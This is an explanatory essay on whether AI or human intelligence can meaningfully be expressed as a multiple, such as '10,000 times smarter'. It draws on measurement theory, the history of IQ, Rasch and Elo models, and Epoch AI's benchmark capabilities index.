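# Measuring Intelligence as a Multiple of Human Ability, and the Prospect of Rapid Growth Beyond It

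## What would it mean to be ten times as intelligent as a human?

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often say it will be ten times smarter than a person, or a thousand times. They usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, told the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul on 5 December 2025 that future machines "will be 10,000 times smarter than us", according to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). Son said that the human brain differs from a goldfish's by the same factor, and that people will one day compare to AI as goldfish now compare to people.

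Son's figure has varied. In October 2023 it was ten times the "sum total of all human intelligence", as reported in Reuters' *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years* (2023). In an interview published in Chinese in October 2026, Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, Son said a thousandfold advantage was beyond doubt, however one defines it. In *CEO Message*, part of SoftBank's report for 2026, Son (2026) gave no multiple and wrote only that AI will "far surpass human intelligence". The claim that a thousandfold advantage is certain under any definition is questionable. Under some definitions of "smarter", a thousandfold gap is easy to state and may be easy to reach, but under others nobody has yet explained what it would mean.

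In AFP's account, Son did not say what the figure of 10,000 referred to. It may be neurons. Neurons can be counted, so "10,000 times as many neurons" is a clear claim, but it is not a claim about intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted roughly three times as many neurons in an African elephant's brain as in a human one, and few people conclude that elephants are three times as smart. The same problem arises with computers. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists training time, energy consumption and parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) as quantities with a true zero, for which ratios make sense. But these quantities all describe what goes into a system. Expressing the resulting intelligence as a multiple requires a scale on which ratios of intelligence also make sense.

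### Four kinds of scale

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members could not even agree on what measurement is. In response, Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) proposed calling any assignment of numbers by rule a measurement, then asking how much the numbers can be changed and still represent what was measured, since numbers that can be changed more freely convey less information.

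| Scale | Alterations it tolerates | What stays true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-for-one swap of numbers | Same or different | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More or less | Scratch-hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Which differences are equal | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
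| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | How many times as much | Metres, kelvin, counts of eggs |

A day at 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than a day at 10°C. That figure comes from the kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the lower limit of temperature, and puts the two days at 293.15 and 283.15. Celsius and Fahrenheit start from zeros chosen for convenience, so dividing one temperature by the other gives a different result on each scale. The result is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit, where the days are at 68 and 50 degrees. Equal differences in temperature remain equal on all three scales. If a third day is at 30°C, or 86°F, the step from the second day to the third equals the step from the first to the second on every scale. With length, ratios are also the same in any unit. A 20-metre wall is twice as long as a 10-metre wall, and it is still twice as long when the two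 are measured in feet, at about 65.6 and 32.8.

An ordinal scale ranks scores but does not allow even the steps between them to be compared. Suppose three successive AI systems score 1, 2 and 3 on a test that shows only which system is better. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 would record the same facts, although the first set looks like steady progress and the second like an explosion. Claims about growth, like claims about multiples, therefore need more than a ranking. In remarks reported by Quartz (2026), Son said in June 2026 that models designing their own successors would become "exponentially smarter than all of us", but "exponentially" has no meaning on an ordinal scale. The statistician I. J. Good launched the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 with the plainer claim that each machine designs a better one. Relabelling the scores does not affect that claim, because it depends only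 on their order.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal. He added that psychologists try to bring them close to interval scales and do not need to define zero intelligence, because the human attributes they study vary little compared with the total amount present. For the same reason, someone comparing the temperatures of two summer days can ignore absolute zero. But a forecaster who says "ten times as intelligent as a human" is no longer comparing people with each other and does need to define zero intelligence.

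Statisticians have long disputed this typology. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis, especially when they build it into statistical software. Much of the dispute concerns which calculations researchers may run on which data, and Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data is often useful, though strictly improper. But the dispute does not make it meaningful to call one day twice as hot as another when that ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero.

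An attribute first measured on one kind of scale can later be measured on another. Mineralogists rank hardness on the Mohs scale by seeing which material scratches which, and this gives only an order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop devised other tests that put hardness on a ratio scale. The lack of a ratio scale for intelligence today therefore doesn't prove that one is impossible, but someone would have to find the measurement procedure.

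### Why lengths add up and minds may not

Representational measurement theory, which David Krantz, R. Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set out in full in 1971, describes what such a procedure must achieve. It starts with objects and the relations among them, and the theorist then asks whether numbers can mirror those relations. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, say that numbers look promising where people have a clear sense of "greater than". According to IEEE's *Measurement Theory*, a ratio scale usually requires numbers that preserve both the order of the objects and what happens when one joins them together, an operation the theory calls concatenation.

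Rods satisfy this easily. Lay two side by side and one sees which is longer. Lay them end to end and they form a new rod. Write *a* ∘ *b* for the joined rod and *f* for the number that stands for length. The theory asks for an *f* such that

*f*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*),

with longer rods getting larger numbers. If *f* works, so does any positive multiple of it, which is all that happens when one changes from metres to feet. Adding a constant *k* to every length fails, since the left side of the equation then grows by *k* and the right side by 2*k*. Squaring fails too: two 10-metre rods make a 20-metre rod, but 100 plus 100 is not 400. The equation therefore leaves no freedom except the size of the unit, and that is the definition of a ratio scale. It also gives "twice" a physical meaning. The 20-metre wall is twice the other because two walls of 10 metres, end to end, match it. The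 idea is an old one. In Euclid's *Elements*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, one magnitude measures another when the second is a whole multiple of the first.

Minds may not meet the first requirement, that they can be put in order. An order requires that any two minds can be compared, and Perrier notes that one AI system may beat another at some tasks and lose to it at others, in which case a single ranking from less to more capable might not exist. We can get a ranking by comparing systems on a fixed set of tasks, but it depends on the tasks chosen, and a different set may reverse it.

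Joining is worse, because it is unclear what operation on two minds would correspond to laying rods end to end. Letting them talk is an obvious candidate, so suppose that two people each solve 50 of 100 puzzles and then pool their answers. The pair has 50 answers if they solved the same puzzles and 100 if they solved different ones, so no formula based only on their separate scores, including addition, can predict the pair's score. In real collaboration, a confident partner who is wrong can even make the pair do worse than its better member would alone, whereas adding a rod never makes the whole shorter. Son's "sum total of all human intelligence" presupposes that this kind of addition works. So does the goldfish comparison, if taken literally, because 10,000 goldfish would have to add up to one person.

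In principle, intelligence could be measured on a ratio scale even though it cannot be physically added. Temperatures do not add either (pour one bucket of water at 10°C into another and the mixture stays at 10°C), yet kelvin is a ratio scale. Stevens thought that measurement theory gave physical addition too much prominence, and argued that one could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two in the same pan. The psychologist Joel Michell holds a rival view of measurement, in which the ratios already exist in the world. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, defines measuring as estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit, and accepts that quantities that do not add physically can be measured this way.

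Calling something ten times as intelligent as a human requires a way to tell when two ratios of intelligence are equal. For temperature, thermodynamics provides a way to compare ratios. An ideal heat engine takes in heat from a hot body and gives off heat to a cold one in proportion to their temperatures, so the ratio of the heats gives the ratio of the temperatures. Nothing comparable exists for intelligence. Stevens's sone scale for loudness uses another method, which is to ask listeners how many times as loud one tone is as another. One could ask judges how many times as smart one person seems as another, and they would probably produce numbers, but it is far from obvious that the numbers would agree or describe anything beyond the judges' impressions. Son's figure of 10,000 is perhaps best read as one observer's judgement of this sort about something that does not exist yet.

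### Faster, more numerous, or better

Some versions of "ten times smarter" avoid these difficulties. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms superhuman intelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together perform far better than anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, as people think better than chimpanzees or dolphins.

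Speed can be expressed as a multiple because lengths of time form a ratio scale. A machine thinks ten times as fast as a person if it does ten hours of the person's thinking in one hour. Bostrom imagines a software copy of a human brain running 10,000 times as fast as the original, and estimates that it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that rate equal about four and a half years. Son's figure could be literally true if it refers to speed. But while a copy of a brain would speed up evenly, a machine built differently has a different speed ratio for each task. A pocket calculator does long division far faster than people but doesn't beat them at anything else. Speed also doesn't help with problems that the slower mind would never solve. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life,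 would ever arrive at a human insight.

Counting minds is simpler still. Stevens called number itself the foremost ratio scale, so ten copies of a system are ten times as many as one. Son has sometimes seemed to mean something close to this. In June 2024, according to Quartz, he predicted that AI models would work together like the neurons of a brain. It is less certain how much ten copies would achieve. Identical copies are like the people in the puzzle example who solve the same 50, and the tenth adds nothing unless they divide up the work or happen to try different approaches. If the work splits cleanly, as in translating a thousand letters, ten copies finish about ten times as much in a day.

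Quality of thinking has no unit, but one could call a mind ten times as good as a person if it does as well as ten people working together. That multiple depends on the task and on how the people are organised, and it doesn't exist for tasks that no number of people could do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of several young experts. Kasparov won with difficulty after 62 moves, which by this method would make him more than 50,000 times as good as an average member of the crowd. But the result depended heavily on how the crowd organised itself and whose advice it took, and without the experts it would presumably have lost sooner.

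### What the scale would be a scale of

A scale of intelligence would measure rather different things under each of the main working definitions. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, after allowing for what the learner already knew and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Roughly, this means a machine would be ten times as intelligent as a person if it reached the same skill from a tenth of the experience. Hours of practice and numbers of examples can be counted, which provides part of a ratio scale. Allowing for prior knowledge is the hard part, particularly for a system that has already been trained on much of what people have written.

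Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula takes a weighted average of the agent's success across all those environments. Success in each environment is capped, so no score can exceed 1. If a human scored 0.2, no machine could be more than five times as intelligent. On this scale, Son's thousandfold advantage "however you define it" would be impossible unless humans scored 0.001 or less.

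Psychologists tend to use a third definition. A statement that Linda Gottfredson drafted in 1994 and 51 other researchers signed defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly from experience. Nobody can observe this capability directly, so researchers have to infer it from people's performance on many different tests. The best-known resulting scale is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Son has also used this measure. In Barcelona in February 2017, he predicted that within three decades a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human, as Pressman (2017) reported in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*.

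## Do IQ tests show how many times smarter one person is than another?

They don't, although the first IQs were quotients, which can easily give that impression. The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon grouped test questions by the age at which ordinary children could answer them, so a tester could give each child a mental age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University later multiplied the result by 100. By this formula, a six-year-old who does as well as the average nine-year-old has an IQ of 9 ÷ 6 × 100, or 150.

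The IQ of 150 is a ratio of ages. It would mean that the child is 1.5 times as intelligent as the average six-year-old only if the average nine-year-old is too. Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues, in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927), thought that nobody knew such ratios even roughly. For all anyone knew, the average twelve-year-old might have one and a quarter times the intellect of the average six-year-old, or twice it, or ten times.

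Later data on growth do not favour the ratio of 1.5. Wilson (1987), in *A New Method for Representing Mental Growth*, used tests of more than 450 pairs of twins in Louisville, Kentucky. Wilson measured how far scores rose from each age to the next in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) and added up the steps. The total since birth was 26.08 at age six and 28.45 at age nine. If newborns had no mental ability, nine-year-olds would have 1.09 times as much as six-year-olds. But Wilson treated the level at birth as unknown, and any level above zero would bring the ratio closer to 1.

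The quotient fails for adults because average test performance eventually stops rising with age. According to Thorndike and colleagues, the average 25-year-old had a mental age of about 14 on one of the best tests of the 1920s. Dividing 14 by 25 and multiplying by 100 gives this ordinary adult an IQ of 56. Testers usually avoided such results by treating every adult as if they were 16 or 18. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone objected in *The Mental Age Concept* (1926) that if 16-year-olds and 40-year-olds have the same average score, one could just as well call that score a mental age of 40. A score above every age group's average also corresponds to no mental age. Thurstone recommended dropping the quotient and reporting where people stand among others of their own age. David Wechsler's test for adults did this from 1939, and all modern IQ tests do it now.

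### What a modern IQ measures

Suppose a 30-year-old answers 52 of 80 questions correctly on an IQ test. The publisher has already given the test to a sample of people about that age, and 84% of them scored below 52. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, 84% of the area lies below the point one standard deviation above the average. The publisher sets the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so this person has an IQ of 115.

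| Share of people who score lower | Standard deviations above average | IQ | The same score with the average reset to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 84% | 1 | 115 | 15 |
| 98% | 2 | 130 | 30 |
| 99.96% | 3.33 | 150 | 50 |

Setting the average IQ at 100 is only a convention, kept because people were used to the old quotient. If the average were set at 0, the table would contain the same information, but the ratios between scores would change. An IQ of 130 is 1.13 times an IQ of 115, but on the reset scale those scores become 30 and 15, and the first is twice the second. An IQ of 150 is 1.5 times the average on the usual scale, but on the reset scale the ratio is undefined, because it would require dividing 50 by 0. Son's computer with 1,000 times the average IQ would score 100,000 on the usual scale, but on the reset scale it would score 1,000 times 0, which is the same as the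 average person's score.

IQs can rank people without assuming that intelligence is normally distributed, but comparing the differences between IQs requires that assumption. Test publishers adjust raw scores to fit a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 only if intelligence itself has a normal distribution. Thorndike and colleagues admitted they knew very little about whether it does.

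An IQ of 300 would be 13.3 standard deviations above the average, which on a normal curve corresponds to about one person in 10⁴⁰. The highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and the highest among everyone who has ever lived would have about 200, so nobody would rank high enough to score 300. Under the old quotient, which divided mental age by actual age, a six-year-old who performs like an average 18-year-old has an IQ of 300, but that child has only ordinary adult ability. For a score of 300 to represent superhuman ability, the scale would have to be based on something other than rank.

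### Thurstone's absolute zero

Thurstone tried to build such a scale. The method, which Thurstone described in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925), uses questions that children of different ages have all attempted. In data from 3,000 London schoolchildren, 39.1% of seven-year-olds and 68.2% of eight-year-olds answered one particular question correctly. If ability follows a normal curve at each age, the question lies 0.28 standard deviations above the seven-year-olds' average and 0.47 below the eight-year-olds'. Write *M* for an age group's average and *σ* for its standard deviation. Both groups faced the same question, so

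*M*₇ + 0.28*σ*₇ = *M*₈ − 0.47*σ*₈.

Each shared question adds an equation of this kind. Together, the equations can be used to work out how far the average moves from one age to the next and how the spread changes. Thurstone found that the spread grew with age. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* (1927), he reported that on a sentence-completion test it was more than twice as large in the last year of American high school as in second grade. At that time he still wrote that such scales have no real zero.

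Thurstone changed his mind by accident. In his autobiographical essay *L. L. Thurstone*, he recalled that his research assistant Annette McBroom, without being asked, plotted each age group's spread (*σ*) against its average (*M*), and the points fell on a straight line. If *σ* = *a* + *bM*, the spread reaches zero at *M* = −*a*/*b*. A spread cannot be negative, so Thurstone took this point as the zero of intelligence and published the result in 1928. He loosely compared the reasoning to the kinetic theory of gases. Absolute zero can be estimated in a similar way, by extending the line along which a gas shrinks as it cools. On several tests the zero of intelligence fell some months before birth, and neurologist friends assured him that this could be justified.

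The result is ingenious, but it depends on ability following a normal curve at every age and on the line staying straight far below the youngest children tested. It also depends on treating zero variation as zero ability, which seems to me the weakest step.

 Ten copies of one chess program all play equally well, so their spread is zero, but they can still beat most people.

Small changes in the line also move the zero a long way. On the sentence-completion test the relation was curved, so lines through different grades give different zeros. By a rough calculation from Thurstone's published figures, a straight line through grades two and six puts the zero 16.4 second-grade standard deviations below the second-grade average, and a line through grades six and eight puts it 2.5 below. The average eighth-grader has 1.2 times the language ability of the average second-grader with the first zero,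 and 2.2 times with the second.

In Japan, 鮫島 (Samejima, 1959), in *鈴木ビネー知能測定法における素点に立脚した絶対尺度の構成*, could not find an absolute zero in data from 15,820 children aged 4 to 12 and a half. An earlier analysis, which used about a quarter as much data and scaled the children by their success on each question, had found that the spread grew with age. Samejima scaled them by their total scores instead, and the spread came out almost the same at every age, so it could not be extrapolated back to zero. If the existence of an absolute zero depends on which reasonable scaling method is used, the zero is probably a product of the method.

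Thorndike and colleagues set their own zero point, partly by a consensus of judges. On their scale, adults with a mental age of 4 scored about 26 and adults with a mental age of six and a half scored about 30. The second score is 15% higher than the first, while the mental age is 62% higher. Bayley (1949) described the ideal as a single test in absolute units that follows the same children from birth to maturity. Nearly four decades later, Wilson still had to combine several tests to construct a growth curve.

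### The Rasch model

Thurstone's units depended on how much a chosen group of people varied. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch removed that dependence in 1960 by separating a person's ability from a question's difficulty, a step that Bezruczko (2000), in *Thurstone, Measurement For a New Science*, praises for freeing measurement from the averages of arbitrary populations. Rasch's model is the simplest member of item response theory, a family of models that researchers now also fit to AI systems. It works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *θ* is the person's ability and *b* the question's difficulty, then

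odds of a correct answer = e^(*θ* − *b*).

If Anna's ability exceeds Ben's by 1.1, roughly the natural logarithm of 3, then under the model her odds of answering each question correctly are about three times Ben's.

| Question | Ben's chance | Ben's odds | Anna's odds | Anna's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 9 | 27 | 96% |
| Medium | 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Hard | 10% | 1/9 | 1/3 | 25% |

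Anna's chance is 1.07 times Ben's on the easy question and 2.5 times on the hard one, but the ratio of their odds stays the same and does not depend on who else took the test. A gap of 1.1 has the same effect on the odds anywhere on the scale, which is the strongest argument psychometrics has for equal units. The Woodcock–Johnson, a widely used American set of tests, reports scores of this kind, and Anna would score 10 points higher than Ben on it.

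The model still has no true zero. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves *θ* − *b* unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. The Woodcock–Johnson scale puts the average ten-year-old at 500, but any other number would have worked.

Anna has three times Ben's odds of answering a question correctly, but this doesn't show that she is three times as able, because the multiple depends on how we define ability. Suppose we square Rasch's odds measure of ability, do the same for difficulty, and take a square root when predicting answers. Anna is now nine times as able as Ben, and every prediction in the table is the same as before.

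### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

Michell, the psychologist who defines measurement as estimating ratios that already exist in the world, raises the more basic objection that ability might have an order without amounts, as military ranks do. Whether an attribute is a quantity is therefore an empirical question, and Michell complains that psychometricians assume the answer. In 2000 Michell called psychometrics a pathological science, arguing that its practitioners don't test whether attributes are quantities and have adopted Stevens's definition of measurement, which hides the need to test.

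Michell also argued that Rasch's model gets its equal units from the randomness in people's answers, which is strange if that randomness is merely error. If people never slipped or guessed, each person would pass every question up to some difficulty and fail every harder one. Their answers would then rank people and questions but contain no information about the distances between them.

The psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that researchers do test the assumption, because they test models that contain it. Rasch's model predicts that Anna has three times Ben's odds of answering each question correctly. Data can refute this, and often do, because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. Test-makers drop many of the questions that fit badly. The reply is fair, but even a good fit would not single out one scale, because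 the same data would fit a scale on which Anna is three times as able as Ben and one on which she is nine times as able.

A different defence starts from conjoint measurement, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1964 and which doesn't require joining minds together. Suppose Anna does exactly as well on a hard question as Ben does on an easy one. The gap between their abilities then offsets the difference in difficulty between the questions. If Carla does as well on the hard question as Anna does on the easy one, Carla is ahead of Anna by the same amount that Anna is ahead of Ben. Comparing performance is therefore enough to identify equal steps in ability, and researchers can check whether those steps stay equal with other pairs of questions. Michell accepts this as a genuine test. Some psychometricians regard Rasch's model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows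 for chance, but Michell does not. Researchers have seldom run the full set of checks on intelligence tests.

Many psychologists point out that IQ predicts school results and job performance. That is a good reason to use the tests, but ranks can predict too, so prediction doesn't show that IQ is more than a ranking. Even if Michell's critics are entirely right, they have shown only that ability has equal units. Calling one person "twice as intelligent" as another also requires a zero point.

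### Milliseconds, digits and words

Intelligence tests mainly aim to measure what psychologists call *g*, the general factor. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. The same holds for nearly every kind of mental test, and *g* is a statistical summary of what the tests share. Psychologists still disagree about whether it corresponds to one thing in the brain. *The Abilities of Man* (Spearman, 1927) covers how to estimate a person's *g* from a weighted set of tests. But *g* is derived from correlations, which don't change if 50 points are added to everyone's score, so correlations can't show where zero *g* lies.

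Measurements of some mental tasks have a natural zero, and the American psychologist Arthur Jensen hoped to use them to measure intelligence on a ratio scale. From the 1970s he revived mental chronometry, the timing of simple mental acts. In a typical experiment, a person rests a finger on a button, waits for one of several lights to come on, and moves the finger to it as fast as possible. In *The theory of intelligence and its measurement*, Jensen (2011) contrasts the absolute scale of time with the age-based norms of IQ tests. He thought these norms severely limited research into the physical basis of mental differences. In *Clocking the Mind*, he reported times in milliseconds for people aged 3 to 80 and proposed that *g* depends on how fast the activity of nerve cells oscillates.

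Reaction time correlates only moderately with intelligence. In a 2001 study of about 900 Scots in their mid-fifties, Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford found that the correlation between reaction time and IQ-type scores was −0.31 when people responded to a single signal and −0.49 when they chose among four. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose in a straight line as reaction times fell.

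A correlation of −0.49 between reaction time and IQ does not mean that someone with half the reaction time is twice as intelligent. Suppose people take 600 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Someone who takes 300 is three standard deviations faster than average, and the best straight-line prediction puts that person's IQ about one and a half standard deviations above average, at 122. That person is twice as fast, but calling them twice as intelligent would require a law relating intelligence to speed. They would be twice as intelligent if intelligence were proportional to speed, but four times as intelligent if it were proportional to the square of speed. Both laws rank people identically, and the correlations cannot establish either.

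Answering easy questions quickly also differs from solving hard problems. Thorndike and colleagues describe a study in which Hunsicker timed 82 adults and 81 schoolchildren on easy problems, then gave them harder ones until they got fewer than half right. Speed and the difficulty level they reached correlated at just under 0.5, even after a correction for measurement error. Among 63 university students whom Thorndike's own team tested, the correlation was 0.40. The team concluded that speed was too weakly related to level to be used as a measure of it.

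Vocabulary is a better guide. In the American sample behind the 1981 edition of Wechsler's adult test, vocabulary scores correlated at about 0.8 with total IQ. Words can also be roughly counted. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that 20-year-old Americans know about 42,000 dictionary words on average, from 27,000 near the bottom of the range to 52,000 near the top. People near the top know almost twice as many words as people near the bottom, but few people would call them twice as intelligent. The same researchers estimated that the average 60-year-old knows about 48,000 words, and the extra 6,000 presumably reflect 40 more years of reading and conversation.

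Digit span, the longest string of digits that someone can repeat after hearing it once, correlated at about 0.6 with total IQ in the same Wechsler sample. Most adults can repeat about seven digits. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised for more than 200 hours, remembering some groups of digits as running times. His span rose from 7 digits to 79, about eleven times as many. When the researchers tested him with letters instead, his span was about six.

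## Can wins and benchmark scores be turned into multiples of capability?

Wins in games can, as long as the multiple refers to the odds of winning. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives every player a strength. If Anna's strength is *a* and Ben's is *b*, then

chance that Anna beats Ben = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If Anna's strength is 3 and her opponent's is 1, she wins three games out of four, so her odds are 3 to 1. The odds equal the ratio of the strengths, so a player whose strength doubles has twice the odds against every opponent. A player with zero strength always loses. Bradley–Terry strength is therefore a ratio scale.

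Chess players use ratings that the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960. If Anna's rating is *A* and Ben's is *B*, then

chance that Anna beats Ben = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

The two formulas are the same model. Put *a* = 10^(*A*/400) and *b* = 10^(*B*/400) into Bradley and Terry's formula, and it turns into Elo's. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A player doubles in strength by gaining about 120 points. Ratings, unlike strengths, have no true zero, so dividing one by another makes no sense. A player rated 2,800 has about 3,160 times the strength of a player rated 1,400, not twice the strength. (Elo's system counts a draw as half a win.)

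This multiple depends on what counts as a win. Suppose Anna wins 60% of her games against Ben, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a match of 101 games, she wins the match about 98% of the time, which is odds of roughly 50 to 1. With the same play, Anna is 1.5 times as strong as Ben if we rate single games and about 50 times as strong if we rate long matches.

Another problem is that the best chess engines never lose to people. If an engine wins every game against a person, no finite multiple fits the results, and each further win raises the estimate even though the engine has not improved. Yet few players would call it infinitely better at chess. At a high level, players lose only by making clear mistakes, and much of an engine's record comes from not making any. The top engines draw with each other so often that tournament organisers start them from lopsided positions, and the measured gap between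 two engines then depends on which positions the organisers pick.

### Percentages on a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and we can treat each question on it as an opponent that the model beats by answering correctly. This is the Rasch model again, with the question's difficulty replacing the opponent's rating. If the questions are equally hard, a model that gets half of them right has odds of 1 to 1, and one that gets a third right has odds of 1 to 2. The first model's odds are double the second's, so it is twice as strong at answering those questions, but it may not have twice the underlying ability.

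The scores of two models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, illustrate the difficulty. They come from *GPT-5.2*, a results page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 5% | 32% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Chess puzzles | 14% | 48% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
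| Mystery game puzzles | 22% | 23% | 1.05 | 1.06 |

Nothing justifies choosing one of these six multiples over the others as the ratio of the two models' capabilities. The ratio of scores also depends on the mix of questions. Doubling the length of FrontierMath Tier 4 by adding easy questions that both models get right would raise the scores to 52.5% and 66% and lower the ratio from 6.4 to about 1.3.

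Percentage scores have a zero, but scoring zero does not mean having no ability. A model that scores 0% on Tier 4 may be excellent at school mathematics. The scale also has a maximum. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch now lists a best score of 100%, which no future model can beat, however capable it is.

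### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch tries to get round these limits by combining about 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

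The function *σ*, which statisticians call the link function, is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a much weaker model scores close to 0%, and a much stronger one scores close to 100%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise between these extremes. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard can detect small differences in capability, but only within a narrow range.

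A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models link those benchmarks by having scores on both.

The table below gives worked examples for two invented benchmarks. Benchmark X has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Benchmark Y has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2.

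| Model's ECI | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 170 | 95% | 88% |

Epoch's method runs this calculation backwards. A new model that scores 88% on Y gets an index value of 170, from which we can predict a score of 95% on X.

As in the Rasch model, the zero of the index is arbitrary. Its unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every *C* and *D* and halving the slopes leaves the predicted scores the same. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0. This puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI sets the same two models at 130 and 150. GPT-5's score is therefore 1.46 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 1.15 times on the second. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research,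 adapts Epoch's method and sets a model called Kimi K2.7 at 0, so no other model's score can be expressed as a multiple of Kimi's.

We could get true multiples from Elo ratings by converting points back into strengths, but that doesn't work here because the slopes differ between benchmarks. A 20-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 on benchmark X and by 55 on benchmark Y. One can still define a model's strength as e^*C*, but the result depends on the unit chosen for *C*, which is arbitrary. GPT-5 has 2.3 times the strength of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the units of Ho and colleagues, and about 485 million times in ECI points.

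Epoch AI does not claim that its index supports multiples. In its FAQ, it describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves" and says that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, which is a claim that the index is an interval scale. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. When the index launched, for instance, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete.

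The index can be checked against how impressive people found each model, and it does not match especially well. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that people had already got used to the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the index's estimates for early models rest on sparse data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither provides an independent way to tell which step was larger.

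In early December 2026 the best score on the index was 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, and Epoch was tracking 248 models. The record had been about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) and about 162 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5). Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index. Opus 4.5's, for example, rose from about 150 in earlier versions to 152 now.

The two leaders are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes a rival index that has Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra.

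A score of 173 is not a multiple of human ability either. Epoch's Luke Emberson has written that the index has no human baseline and no value that corresponds to human-level general intelligence. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human results to the same framework, so one can say that a model outscores experts on these particular tests, which the experts took with limited time. But a human baseline is only another point on the scale and does not supply the zero that a multiple would require.

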